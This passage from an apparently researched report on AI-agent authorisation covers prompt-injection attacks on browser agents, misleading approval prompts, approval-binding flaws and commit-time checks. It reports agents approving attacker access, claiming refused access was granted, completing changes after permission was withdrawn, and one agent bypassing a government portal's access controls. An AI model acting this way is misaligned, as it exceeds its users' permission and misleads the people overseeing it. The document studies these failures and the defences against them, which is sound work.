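The 73 authorised runs show that the gate did not stop the attacks simply by refusing everything. The near-miss test, which used two similarly named Billing Workspace accounts, was harder. Each time Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account, the gate rejected it. If the envelope had specified only the program, the gate would have allowed those approvals, so an envelope has to include every value that matters.

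The attack succeeded less often in a side test that used different pages and no defence. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the request in four of ten runs. It never did so when the note was less direct and in small print.

The gate also doesn't protect the user from the agent's final message. In 49 of the 53 gated consent attacks, the agent told the user to approve the access review as a next step. In two more, it said the access had been approved, although the service had refused it. A user who follows the agent's advice will grant the access personally, and no check on the agent's requests will stop that. The service should therefore report its refusal to the user directly.

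### Why labelled pages made a written policy look stronger

Hossen also tried stating the policy in the agent's prompt, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval or a grant. The agent still completed the unauthorised approval in seven of ten runs, and it failed to complete one of ten approvals that the user had asked for.

With the same instruction, only one attack in ten succeeded on another version of the pages. In that version, the web addresses named each party's role, the page's code marked the attacker's note as untrusted, and the consent page used the phrases "OAuth consent" and "Authorize app". The instruction warned about untrusted text and about OAuth and consent screens, so the model could apply it largely by matching words. On the neutral pages, the consent screen was called an access review and nothing identified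 the note as hostile, so the model had to work out that the instruction applied.

If the instruction worked equally well on both versions, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time with ten runs on each. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which label helped most. The labels alone didn't protect the agent, since all ten attacks succeeded on each version without the instruction.

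Real attackers don't label their text, so a developer who tests a prompt on pages that label it will overestimate how well the prompt works. This mistake is easy to make because test pages need names and "attacker" is an obvious one. The gate stopped every attack on both versions because it compares values and ignores the wording around them.

### Who writes the envelope

These results depend on a correct envelope, which was easy to produce in the experiment. In some runs the researcher wrote it by hand. In others, a short program checked the user's task for two fixed forms of request and returned an empty envelope for anything else. People don't phrase their requests to fit a program, and a program that accepted more varied phrasing would make mistakes. Each mistake would either block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't.

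*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating the user's instructions into a structured permission language that people can inspect and audit. A language model is the obvious tool for this, but it should see only the user's request and the list of tools, and the user should confirm the result, as with ceLLMate's policies.

Sharma and colleagues put the translation in the service that receives the request. Their system, PAuth, handles a request such as "if my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account" in four steps:

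1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and each bank receives a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code extracts from it the one payment Chase should expect, which is a quarter of the Citi balance, paid to Citi, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs it. The agent carries the signed figure to Chase but can't alter it.
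4. Chase calculates $300 and accepts that payment. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

The model at Chase reads only the signed task and the tool descriptions, so no hostile page reaches it. If the program it writes breaks the system's strict grammar and retries also fail, the task authorises nothing. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls with altered values, substituted tools or skipped conditions.

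PAuth assumes that the user has written an unambiguous task, that every participating service can run a language model, and that the model translates correctly. It also doesn't cover prices that change during the transaction, so the airline would still have to check the current fare as it makes the booking.

The design also reveals the whole task to every service involved. For the flight, the airline would learn that the user is willing to pay $600 when the fare is $500. Even an honest airline might use that information when it sets its next offer. It is therefore better to keep a spending limit where the seller can't see it, such as with the user's bank or in code on the user's machine. The airline needs only the details it has to check, such as the destination and the number of seats.

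### Tasks that name nothing

Some requests contain no details to compare an action against. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "triage these tickets". The request states a goal but not which operations, recipients or time limits the user would accept. The model fills in those details from whatever it reads, including text that strangers wrote.

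Hossen's gate refuses such requests. If the user asked the assistant to "complete any pending setup tasks", the gate would reject a legitimate webhook address as well as a hostile one, and the user would have to repeat the request with the address included. The attack pages never listed a legitimate address, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would inconvenience users.

PAuth offers a less strict version. When a value depends on a file or a model's judgement, the service cannot match it automatically, so it asks the user. The agent can also look up the value in advance and highlight it in the task for the user to check and sign. This returns the decision to the user, who may have no better source for the address than the page the agent read.

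Even the flight request, which gives a destination, a maximum price and a card, doesn't specify a date. The user meant the flight on the page they had open, but an envelope without the flight number would permit any flight to Lisbon under $600, on any date. Code in the browser could read the flight number from the airline's booking data when the user submits the request and add it to the envelope before the model reads any reviews.

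A developer can set stricter limits on actions that could do more harm. For example, an assistant that sorts support tickets can safely have broad permission to add labels and none to issue refunds.

### Routes around the gate

A gate protects only the route it covers. Hossen's simulated service had one way to grant access, which the gate covered, but a real service may have several. An attacker who can't get the assistant to approve a connector might instead get it to create an access key, invite a new member to the account or change the recovery email address. On an airline's site, buying a gift voucher charges the card just as buying a ticket does.

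The best place for the check is therefore where these routes meet, usually the sink. One check in the payment service covers tickets, vouchers and seat upgrades, while a check on the "Book" button covers only one of them. Actions that grant access are harder to cover, because invitations, keys and connectors may be separate features with separate code. The service's developers would have to list every action that gives someone else access and apply the envelope to each.

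Software on the user's side can make some checks when the service doesn't. A webhook request contains the full address, so a browser extension could compare that address with the envelope before the request is sent, much as ceLLMate checks outgoing requests. But an extension may not be able to check a consent approval this way, because the request may contain only a reference to something the service has stored, which only the service can match to a program and account.

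Another difficulty with a gate in the service is telling the agent's requests from the user's, because an assistant in the user's browser sends the same cookies as the user. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), a post from a company that sells login software, describes the same problem for programs that use access tokens, where the audit log shows the user's name whether the user, a script, an agent or a thief made the request. Applying the envelope to every request would stop the user from approving anything by hand, while applying it to none would let the attack work. Hossen's testbed avoided the problem because only the agent connected to it. An organisation running agents on its own software can arrange the same thing, but an assistant on a public website needs its own credential.

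### What an OAuth scope can carry

OAuth is widely used on the web to give a program limited access to a user's account. The user approves a request on a consent screen, and the program receives an access token instead of the user's password. The token has scopes, each naming a kind of access such as reading files or making transfers. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

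A token's scope can allow reading but not paying, so a token is an improvement on a full session. But Sharma and colleagues object that scopes specify the type of operation and not its values. To let an agent transfer $100 to Bob, the user must let it make transfers in general. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a scope for reading files similarly omits the purpose, the permitted recipients and when the task is finished. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, also uses coarse scopes for authorisation.

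Defining more scopes wouldn't help much. A bank would need one for each combination of amount and recipient, and none could express "a quarter of my balance". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry exact values, but Sharma and colleagues argue that each call would still need its own approval, and that users asked for many approvals start to accept them automatically. This objection is strong for a task with ten payments but weaker for the flight, where the user makes one purchase and could reasonably approve one token for it.

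### Whether narrow credentials stop the action

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrow credentials separately from the model's behaviour. In most tests of a defence, the model makes a new choice in each run, so a difference in results may come from the model or the defence. Hagverdiyev instead recorded one request from a model that had read hostile text, then submitted the same request with different credentials, resetting the service each time.

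The study considers a model compromised when it requests an action the task doesn't permit. Harm occurs only if the service then carries out the request. A credential can't undo the compromise, because the model has already chosen its request, but it can prevent the service from carrying it out.

Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After reading hostile text, they made 2,054 requests outside the task. The service carried out 1,649 of these requests under a broad credential, but none under a credential limited to the task's actions and resources. Under the limited credential, it did not refuse any permitted tool request.

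The other 405 requests failed even with the broad credential, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrow one. The researcher also wrote the permissions for each task, so the experiment tests enforcement but doesn't show whether anyone could write such permissions at scale. Tying the credential to its holder, or checking requests with a separate policy program, couldn't have improved the result, which was already zero. Holder-bound tokens guard against theft, which this part of the study didn't test.

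A refusal may also leave the user's task unfinished. The models had one more turn after a refusal, and they continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The study counted doing nothing as safe, so those figures are weak evidence of how many tasks the models completed.

Assistants also exceed their authority when no attacker is present. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public data on Australia's Medicare portal during a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The agent bypassed the portal's access controls (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to individual patients' or clients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*).

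### Passing on less authority

An assistant may hand part of its work to another agent, which should never gain authority in the process. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scope as four sets: R for permitted resources, A for permitted types of action, D for permitted classes of data, and X for pairs of actions that an agent must not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the resulting scope is

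S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent keeps only the permissions they share and must follow the prohibitions on both. Suppose the flight assistant may read fares and pay, and it delegates the search to an agent that may read fares and email. The search agent may then read fares, but it may not read email or pay. If the assistant's scope forbids combining private email with public posts, every agent further down the chain inherits that rule.

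The result depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If "pay" is a single type, the scope can't distinguish paying for a ticket from paying for a voucher. The four sets also have no place for an amount, so a spending limit needs a separate budget.

A credential may be unable to express the exact limit. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) deals with this by giving the agent no credentials. The agent submits an approved request to a broker, a trusted program that obtains a short-lived credential for that one action. In the paper's example, an agent wants to open one port in a firewall on Amazon's cloud. The credential can be limited to adding a rule to that firewall. If the credential can't specify the port and the permitted addresses, the broker checks those itself before it forwards the request. The broker also records each approval's unique number, so the agent can't use the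 same approval twice.

The same arrangement would work for buying the flight. The broker would hold the card, and the assistant could request a payment without being able to type the card number into any other form. But the broker has to receive the real payment request, not just the assistant's description of the purchase, because a hijacked assistant could describe a voucher as a ticket.

### Current proposals

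Several groups are trying to standardise how an agent carries its user's permission. Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that expire within six months unless someone updates them.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has the most support so far. People at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta wrote the draft, and an IETF working group has adopted it. It applies OAuth and existing standards for identifying software rather than defining a new protocol. That should make it easier to deploy, but a service would still need some way to express a limit such as one seat to Lisbon.

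*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) also builds on OAuth. The tokens in this draft identify the agent, work only for a named resource and only for the agent that received them, and lose authority as agents pass them on. The proposal that WorkOS describes adds the agent's identity to the consent screen and the token, so a service could tell the agent from its user. A service needs to know who is acting before it can apply an envelope to the right requests, although this doesn't establish what the user asked for.

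Other drafts would also include the task. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) would convey the user's original intent together with the permitted operations. Kroehl's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), an individual submission, proposes a structure that software can evaluate for each agent. This structure comes closest to the envelope in Hossen's gate.

With all of these formats, the service still has to make the comparison. Hossen's agents sent the page's values in every attack run that lacked the written policy. A well-designed token won't change that if the service reads only the agent's name from it.

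A user usually authorizes an OAuth token by clicking on a consent screen, and the agents in the experiment clicked on such screens. If the assistant can reach that screen in the user's session, it can approve a broader token for itself or for an attacker. The user should therefore issue the credential somewhere the assistant can't click, such as on a phone or in a part of the browser that web pages and the assistant can't control.

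## What a person approves and what then runs

Before paying the airline, the assistant may stop and ask, "Book the Lisbon flight for $500?" This confirmation prompt protects the user only if it describes the request the browser is about to send, if it appears somewhere that neither the page nor the model can write to, and if the user's approval authorizes only that request.

Many approval prompts take their wording from the page or the model. Irshad and colleagues write such a prompt's description as f(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the page's label for the button and m is text from the model. An attacker can influence both. A faithful description would be g(θ(a), I), where θ(a) is the true destination, recipient and amount of the action a, and I is the user's instruction. Attacks on the wording are called Lies-in-the-Loop. The attacker pads the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part is out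 of view, or induces the model to write a misleading summary.

A prompt inside the web page has another weakness: the assistant can click it, as Hossen's agents did on the consent page.

### Approvals that covered something else

Even an accurate approval prompt doesn't protect the user if the approval lets something else run. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories about this failure, all for vulnerabilities that the vendors have since fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands on its users' computers. Two concern the code editor Cursor, and two Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In twelve cases the approval never covered what ran, and in the other five something changed between the approval and the action.

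One of the Cursor cases involved installing an MCP server, a program that gives the assistant more tools. The dialog showed the command that would run but hid its arguments. Arguments can completely change what a command does, so even a careful user couldn't have made an informed choice. Cursor fixed this by showing the arguments.

In one of the Claude Code cases, the user approved a plugin at a commit, which is a fixed version of the code identified by a long string of characters. But a branch, which is a movable label for the latest version, can be named with the same string, so Claude Code could fetch the latest code on that branch instead of the approved version. Claude Code now checks that the code it fetched is the approved commit.

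In the OpenClaw case that most resembles a changing fare, a person approved a command to run a script. Someone could rewrite the script before it ran, and OpenClaw would run the new contents because the command had not changed. The fix compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval.

Standing approvals can also be too broad. Choosing "Allow Always" for one exact command in OpenClaw let the same program run with other arguments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to limit each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and not to offer standing approvals for higher-risk operations.

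None of these failures required the user to misread the prompt. The advisories don't measure how often approvals fail, since most come from one product and Santos-Grueiro chose the categories. Each fix checks only one fact, such as the script's contents or the working directory, so a developer who copies one fix could easily leave another gap. On the airline's site, a hidden form field that adds insurance would be a failure of the first kind, and a fare that rises while the user reads the prompt would be a failure of the second.

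### How frameworks match an approval to a call

An agent can propose several tool calls at once, so the framework must match each approval to its call. Santos-Grueiro examined how this works in LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the OpenHands SDK, a library for building coding agents. LangChain's approval feature is optional middleware that pauses chosen calls. Its current documentation, *Human-in-the-loop*, describes a newer mode that handles each call separately.

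| Framework | How it matches approvals to calls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, default mode | By position in the list of pending calls | Decisions in the wrong order could approve the wrong call |
| LangChain, per-call mode | By a separate identifier for each paused call | The facts behind the call can change |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | By the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments | The facts behind the call can change |
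| OpenHands SDK | Runs every pending action after the user confirms | Actions the user barely noticed run with the rest |

LangChain recommends the per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major release. Its documentation also warns of two problems that can occur even when the approval is matched to the right call.

A developer can write a condition that determines which calls need review, and the middleware evaluates it again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. In per-call mode, if several answers are sent together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. For the flight, this could buy two tickets unless the payment carries an idempotency key.

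The fingerprint in OpenAI's SDK is the strictest check of the three, because an approval for a $500 payment doesn't match a call for $700. But it covers only the arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes saving a paused run in a database and resuming it later, so an approved call to book flight A could run the next day with the same arguments but a higher fare. For long waits, the guide recommends recording the version of the agent's code, but that wouldn't show that the fare had changed.

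### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built the Verifiable Action Card, the system that shows the real transfer behind a button labelled "Save draft", to meet all three conditions in a browser. It works as follows:

1. Code marks page text as untrusted before the model reads it.
2. When the model chooses an action, code looks for signs that it will have a lasting effect, such as a form that submits data, a submit button or a keyboard shortcut for sending.
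3. Code reads the form, including its hidden fields, and records the destination site, recipient, amount and any file to upload.
4. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. It adds a warning if the user didn't mention one of them, or if the task involved only reading.
5. The browser shows these details on a card outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default.
6. If the user approves, code inspects the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed.

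The design depends on which sources of information an attacker can reach.

| Source | Trusted? | Role in the approval |
|---|---|---|
| User's typed instruction | Yes | The standard for judging the recipient and amount |
| Page text and button labels | No | Can't settle what the action does |
| Model's reasoning and text | No | Supplies none of the card's description |
| Code that reads pages and acts | Yes | Collects the details and checks them again |
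| Values in the form | Yes, at the moment of reading | Supply the destination, recipient and amount |
| Browser interface outside the page | Yes | Displays the card |

The researchers tested the card in 293 runs, most of them with two models on 24 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 78% of runs with no confirmation, in 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and in none with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, about the same as without it.

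No people took part in these tests. The simulated user shown the card refused every action that carried a warning, while the one shown the ordinary prompt objected only if the label named an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. The 0% therefore means that the code flagged or cancelled every attack that reached that stage, but the tests didn't measure how many people would read the warning and click "Deny".

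The published rules also have gaps. They identify a recipient by the name of the form field, such as "payee" or "iban", or by a value that looks like an email address. A hostile page could put an account number in a field called "reference", and the card would probably not show it as the recipient. An ordinary link that triggers a purchase through a script would match none of the signs in step 2, so no card would appear.

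The flight booking exposes two more problems. The user's instruction mentions $600 but the fare is $500, so a rule that looks for the amount in the instruction would probably add a warning to a correct purchase. The final check covers the recipient and amount but not the flight number, so a script on the page could substitute another flight at the same price after the user approves. An airline version of the card would also have to show and recheck the flight number and date.

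### How often people catch a wrong action

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

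The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure is weaker evidence of carelessness because most of the commands are probably safe.

Poor approval prompts cause part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Of the 290 reports of file problems in that study, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved actions approved automatically. In some of those 80, users had turned prompts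 off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

Better information helps people judge an agent's requests, up to a point. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but several steps earlier it copied the raw invoice rows into that file.

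| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two kinds of prompt could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests in a set where half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

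Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Others first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

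Of those who reviewed everything, 35% approved $12 of travel insurance, compared with 61% of those who had written rules and then saw the prompt. Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Some people in the rules group may also have wanted the insurance, which would make their approval a valid new permission rather than an error. But writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

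*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews and other early research with 12 people that users are often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did notice their attention slipping, and described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, and a product shouldn't treat it as a reason to widen the assistant's permissions.

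### Whether to rely on confirmation

The case for confirmation is that only the user knows what they want. A gate can enforce the $600 limit, but it can't determine whether the user would mind a six-hour layover. People also don't approve everything they see. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of these rejections are probably requests for changes rather than responses to danger. Hossain and colleagues report that *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces, but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

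The opposing view is that people who see frequent prompts learn to accept them, so the safeguard weakens with use. Developers who hold this view try to remove routine prompts, for example by using a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the assistant can act freely but can't damage anything outside. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox can't contain a real payment, because the payment has to take effect outside it.

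A second model can also review each action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has made this the default for many Claude Code users, and in October 2026 it announced plans to do the same in most Claude apps. Anthropic was studying its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss.

An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less flattering result, with the reviewer missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Confirmation prompts are best suited to settling questions of consent,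 and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users often have little or no control over such reviewers.

The evidence supports the critics of frequent prompts. A safeguard that misses most dangerous commands can't be relied on as the last one before a payment, and more prompts would probably make it worse. But a rare prompt about a choice the user understands is worth having, because neither a rule nor a second model can determine which flight the user prefers.

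For the Lisbon booking, code should enforce the price limit and the payee without asking the user. The assistant should ask for approval once, just before payment, in a part of the browser that it can't click. The prompt should show the flight number, date, total and any extras, read from the booking request. The user can then concentrate on whether this is the right flight, and code can check that the request hasn't changed between approval and sending.

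## When permission is withdrawn or changed before the action takes effect

Suppose an agent has prepared a software release, and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The files, destination and specification stay the same, so a release service that checks only whether the files have changed will still publish them. Santos-Grueiro uses this example to show that an unchanged target doesn't prove that anyone still permits the action.

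The flight booking has the same problem. If the user types "never mind, I'll take the train" while the fare is still $500, a conditional request that checks only that the fare version is unchanged will succeed, and the airline will sell a ticket the user no longer wants. An authority envelope fixed at the start of the task won't prevent this either, unless the user's second message can withdraw it.

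Expiry dates solve only part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through it. A call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth, after several agents have passed the work along.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation. Under this rule, the sink may apply an action only if at least one complete five-part justification for that exact action is valid at the commit, the moment when the effect becomes lasting.

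| Part | What it must establish | For the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action did so and hasn't withdrawn it | The user approved one seat on flight A for $500 |
| Premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | The fare and its conditions are the ones the user saw |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to finish first has finished | The airline has accepted the passenger's details |
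| Binding | The request about to run is the approved one | Flight, date, passenger and amount all match |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this route to the action | The user hasn't stopped this booking attempt |

Let σ be the current state of the relevant services, c the exact action and J = (g, P, O, b, e) a justification with its five parts in the order of the table. Then J is valid when

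Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

In words, Shape means that every required part is present exactly once. Trusted means that each part carries a signature from a party entitled to vouch for it, such as the airline for the fare. Coherent means that all the parts belong to the same justification. The remaining five conditions test the parts themselves, and Live, Current, Ready and Eligible depend on σ at the moment of the commit. If C is the set of justifications available, the sink may act when

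∃ J ∈ C such that J is valid

An action needs only one valid justification, so if two managers approve a refund and one withdraws approval, the other's approval still covers it. A standing rule such as "always allow" counts as a grant only if the service that holds the rule derives a separate claim from it for each exact action.

The agent cannot influence any of this evidence. It may carry the identifier of a justification from step to step, but trusted code collects the signed claims directly from the services responsible for the facts.

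### A live approval for an old version

Without the Coherent condition, a service can assemble an approval that nobody gave. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to update a support ticket that has changed since someone first approved the update.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the ticket it covers | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No, its owner revoked it |
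| Is the ticket still at that version? | No | Yes |

Neither approval permits the update now, because approval 3 concerns a version that no longer exists and the owner has withdrawn approval 4. But a service might check separately for a live approval and for a claim about the current version. Approval 3 would satisfy the first check and approval 4 the second, so the update would go ahead. This can happen without any forgery, because both claims are genuine and current.

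The faulty check passes if every part has some valid claim, even when those claims come from different justifications. It should pass only if at least one justification is valid in every part. To enable this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the sink rejects any mixture. This relies on honest record-keeping, because a service that reuses an identifier can make a mixture look like a single justification.

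A similar mixture could arise on the airline's site. The user approves a refundable ticket, the airline changes the conditions, and the user approves the non-refundable version but then cancels. The original approval is still on file. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how often it happens. In one case, removing the Coherent check from a LangChain integration let the mixed approval through, and restoring the check stopped the write.

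### Why the check belongs inside the write

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, sits in front of the sink, authenticates the claims and selects a complete justification. The owner can still revoke the approval after that selection, so the sink has to check again in the same indivisible operation that applies the change, for example while it holds a lock on the record.

The second check should consider every available justification, not just the one CommitGate selected. Otherwise, if the selected approval had just lapsed, the sink would refuse the action even though another approval still covered it.

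A test on three small services compared the atomic check with other defences. Each service received four authorised and four unauthorised requests under each defence. The unauthorised requests included cases of forged or missing evidence, and of approvals or facts that changed before or after an initial check.

| Defence | Unauthorised changes applied, out of 12 | Authorised changes applied, out of 12 |
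|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Recheck the resource before writing | 9 | 12 |
| Full check inside the write | 0 | 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same check inside the write | 0 | 12 |

The last two rows are equally safe, so a service that makes the full check itself doesn't need CommitGate. CommitGate's practical advantages are that it can refuse early, report which evidence is missing, and serve several systems with the same selection code. On average, it added less than a millisecond to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

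### When another service holds the approval

A lock can't span two companies' servers, so it doesn't help when one company holds the approval and another holds the ticket.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which works in three steps:

1. Just before the write, the approval service checks the justification and issues a short-lived permit. The permit specifies the exact action, the expected version of the resource, an expiry time and a number that nobody will use again.
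2. The resource service checks the permit and the current version.
3. In one operation, it applies the change and marks the number as used.

The permit can outlive the approval behind it. If the user revokes the approval after the first step, the resource service will still accept the permit until it expires. Suppose the permit lasts τ seconds and each company's clock is within ε seconds of the true time. If the approval service's clock reads T when it issues the permit, the true time is at least T − ε. The resource service accepts the permit until its own clock reads T + τ, when the true time is at most T + τ + ε. The longest possible interval between issue and use is the difference:

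(T + τ + ε) − (T − ε) = τ + 2ε

If a permit lasts ten seconds and clocks are accurate to a millisecond, an action whose approval has been revoked could still take effect 10.002 seconds after the permit was issued. Immediate revocation would require the two services to coordinate every commit or to support cancelling permits.

A shorter permit lifetime, τ, reduces this exposure but causes more permits to expire unused. When sixteen workers shared one client program, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, because a typical request took 342 milliseconds from issue to use. When each worker had its own process, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all finished within 300. Lifetimes this short are possible only if ordinary code requests the permit after the model has finished thinking, because a permit issued earlier would have to outlast a reasoning step of 5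 to 15 seconds.

Santos-Grueiro also compared reservations with simpler checks when approvals and tickets belonged to separate services. Making the write conditional on the ticket's version let through every write whose approval had been revoked. Rereading both services before the write caught approvals that had already been revoked, but missed those revoked between the rereading and the write. The reservation system blocked the write in both cases, because the approval service would not issue a permit for a revoked approval. None of these live runs included an approval revoked after its permit had been issued, which is the case the τ + 2ε bound describes.

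CONTINUITY, a competing design, has the opposite strengths. When Santos-Grueiro ran its published code, the code rejected an unexpired permit whose source had been revoked, but accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that was already at version 8.

### How agents behave when approval changes

Some of Santos-Grueiro's results are informative because they measure what models do when they could have acted differently. Others follow directly from the set-up. If approval has been withdrawn, but the service doesn't check for it and the agent has no way to find out, completing the task will always be unauthorised. If the service refuses every request that breaks a rule, and the researcher scores requests by the same rule, the failure rate will always be zero.

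The first experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests, such as returning an item. Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change to the customer's account. Four of the five models made the change in all three of their runs, and the fifth did so in one. The agents had no way to know about the withdrawal, so this result is little evidence about the models themselves. When the agents were notified of the withdrawal, none of them changed the account. But the benchmark's official scorer counted all 13 unauthorised changes as complete successes, because it checks only the final database. A high score on a benchmark scored this way therefore doesn't show that an agent stays within its permissions.

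A larger experiment gave agents 18 tasks on local services. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and the facts it depended on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and others had a status tool they could consult. The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each condition ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorised change.

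| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its figures come from a selected set of tasks.

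The "no signal" column mixes the two kinds of result. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent had no tool that could reveal the change, so any completion was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14, Sonnet 5.5 in nine and Gemma in 13. These completions were real lapses, because the agents had instructions stating that the conditions mattered.

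Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. Most of Qwen's failures with notices came from sending the preparation and the final write together, so the notice arrived too late. The status tool helped only when the model called it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did almost every time and Sonnet 5.5 did in a third of its runs. An application should therefore notify the model as soon as the user withdraws a permission instead of waiting for the model to check. Each task ran only once under each condition, so small differences between models mean little.

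A model can't act on a notice that arrives after its last reading, even if it always heeds the notices it sees. In a release test built on OpenHands, agents fixed a bug in a Python library, ran the tests and published the result. Their permission to publish to production was withdrawn after they had read it. When the release service checked only the state of the code, it accepted all 12 unauthorised releases from GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The code passed its tests every time, so nothing in the result would have alerted a reviewer.

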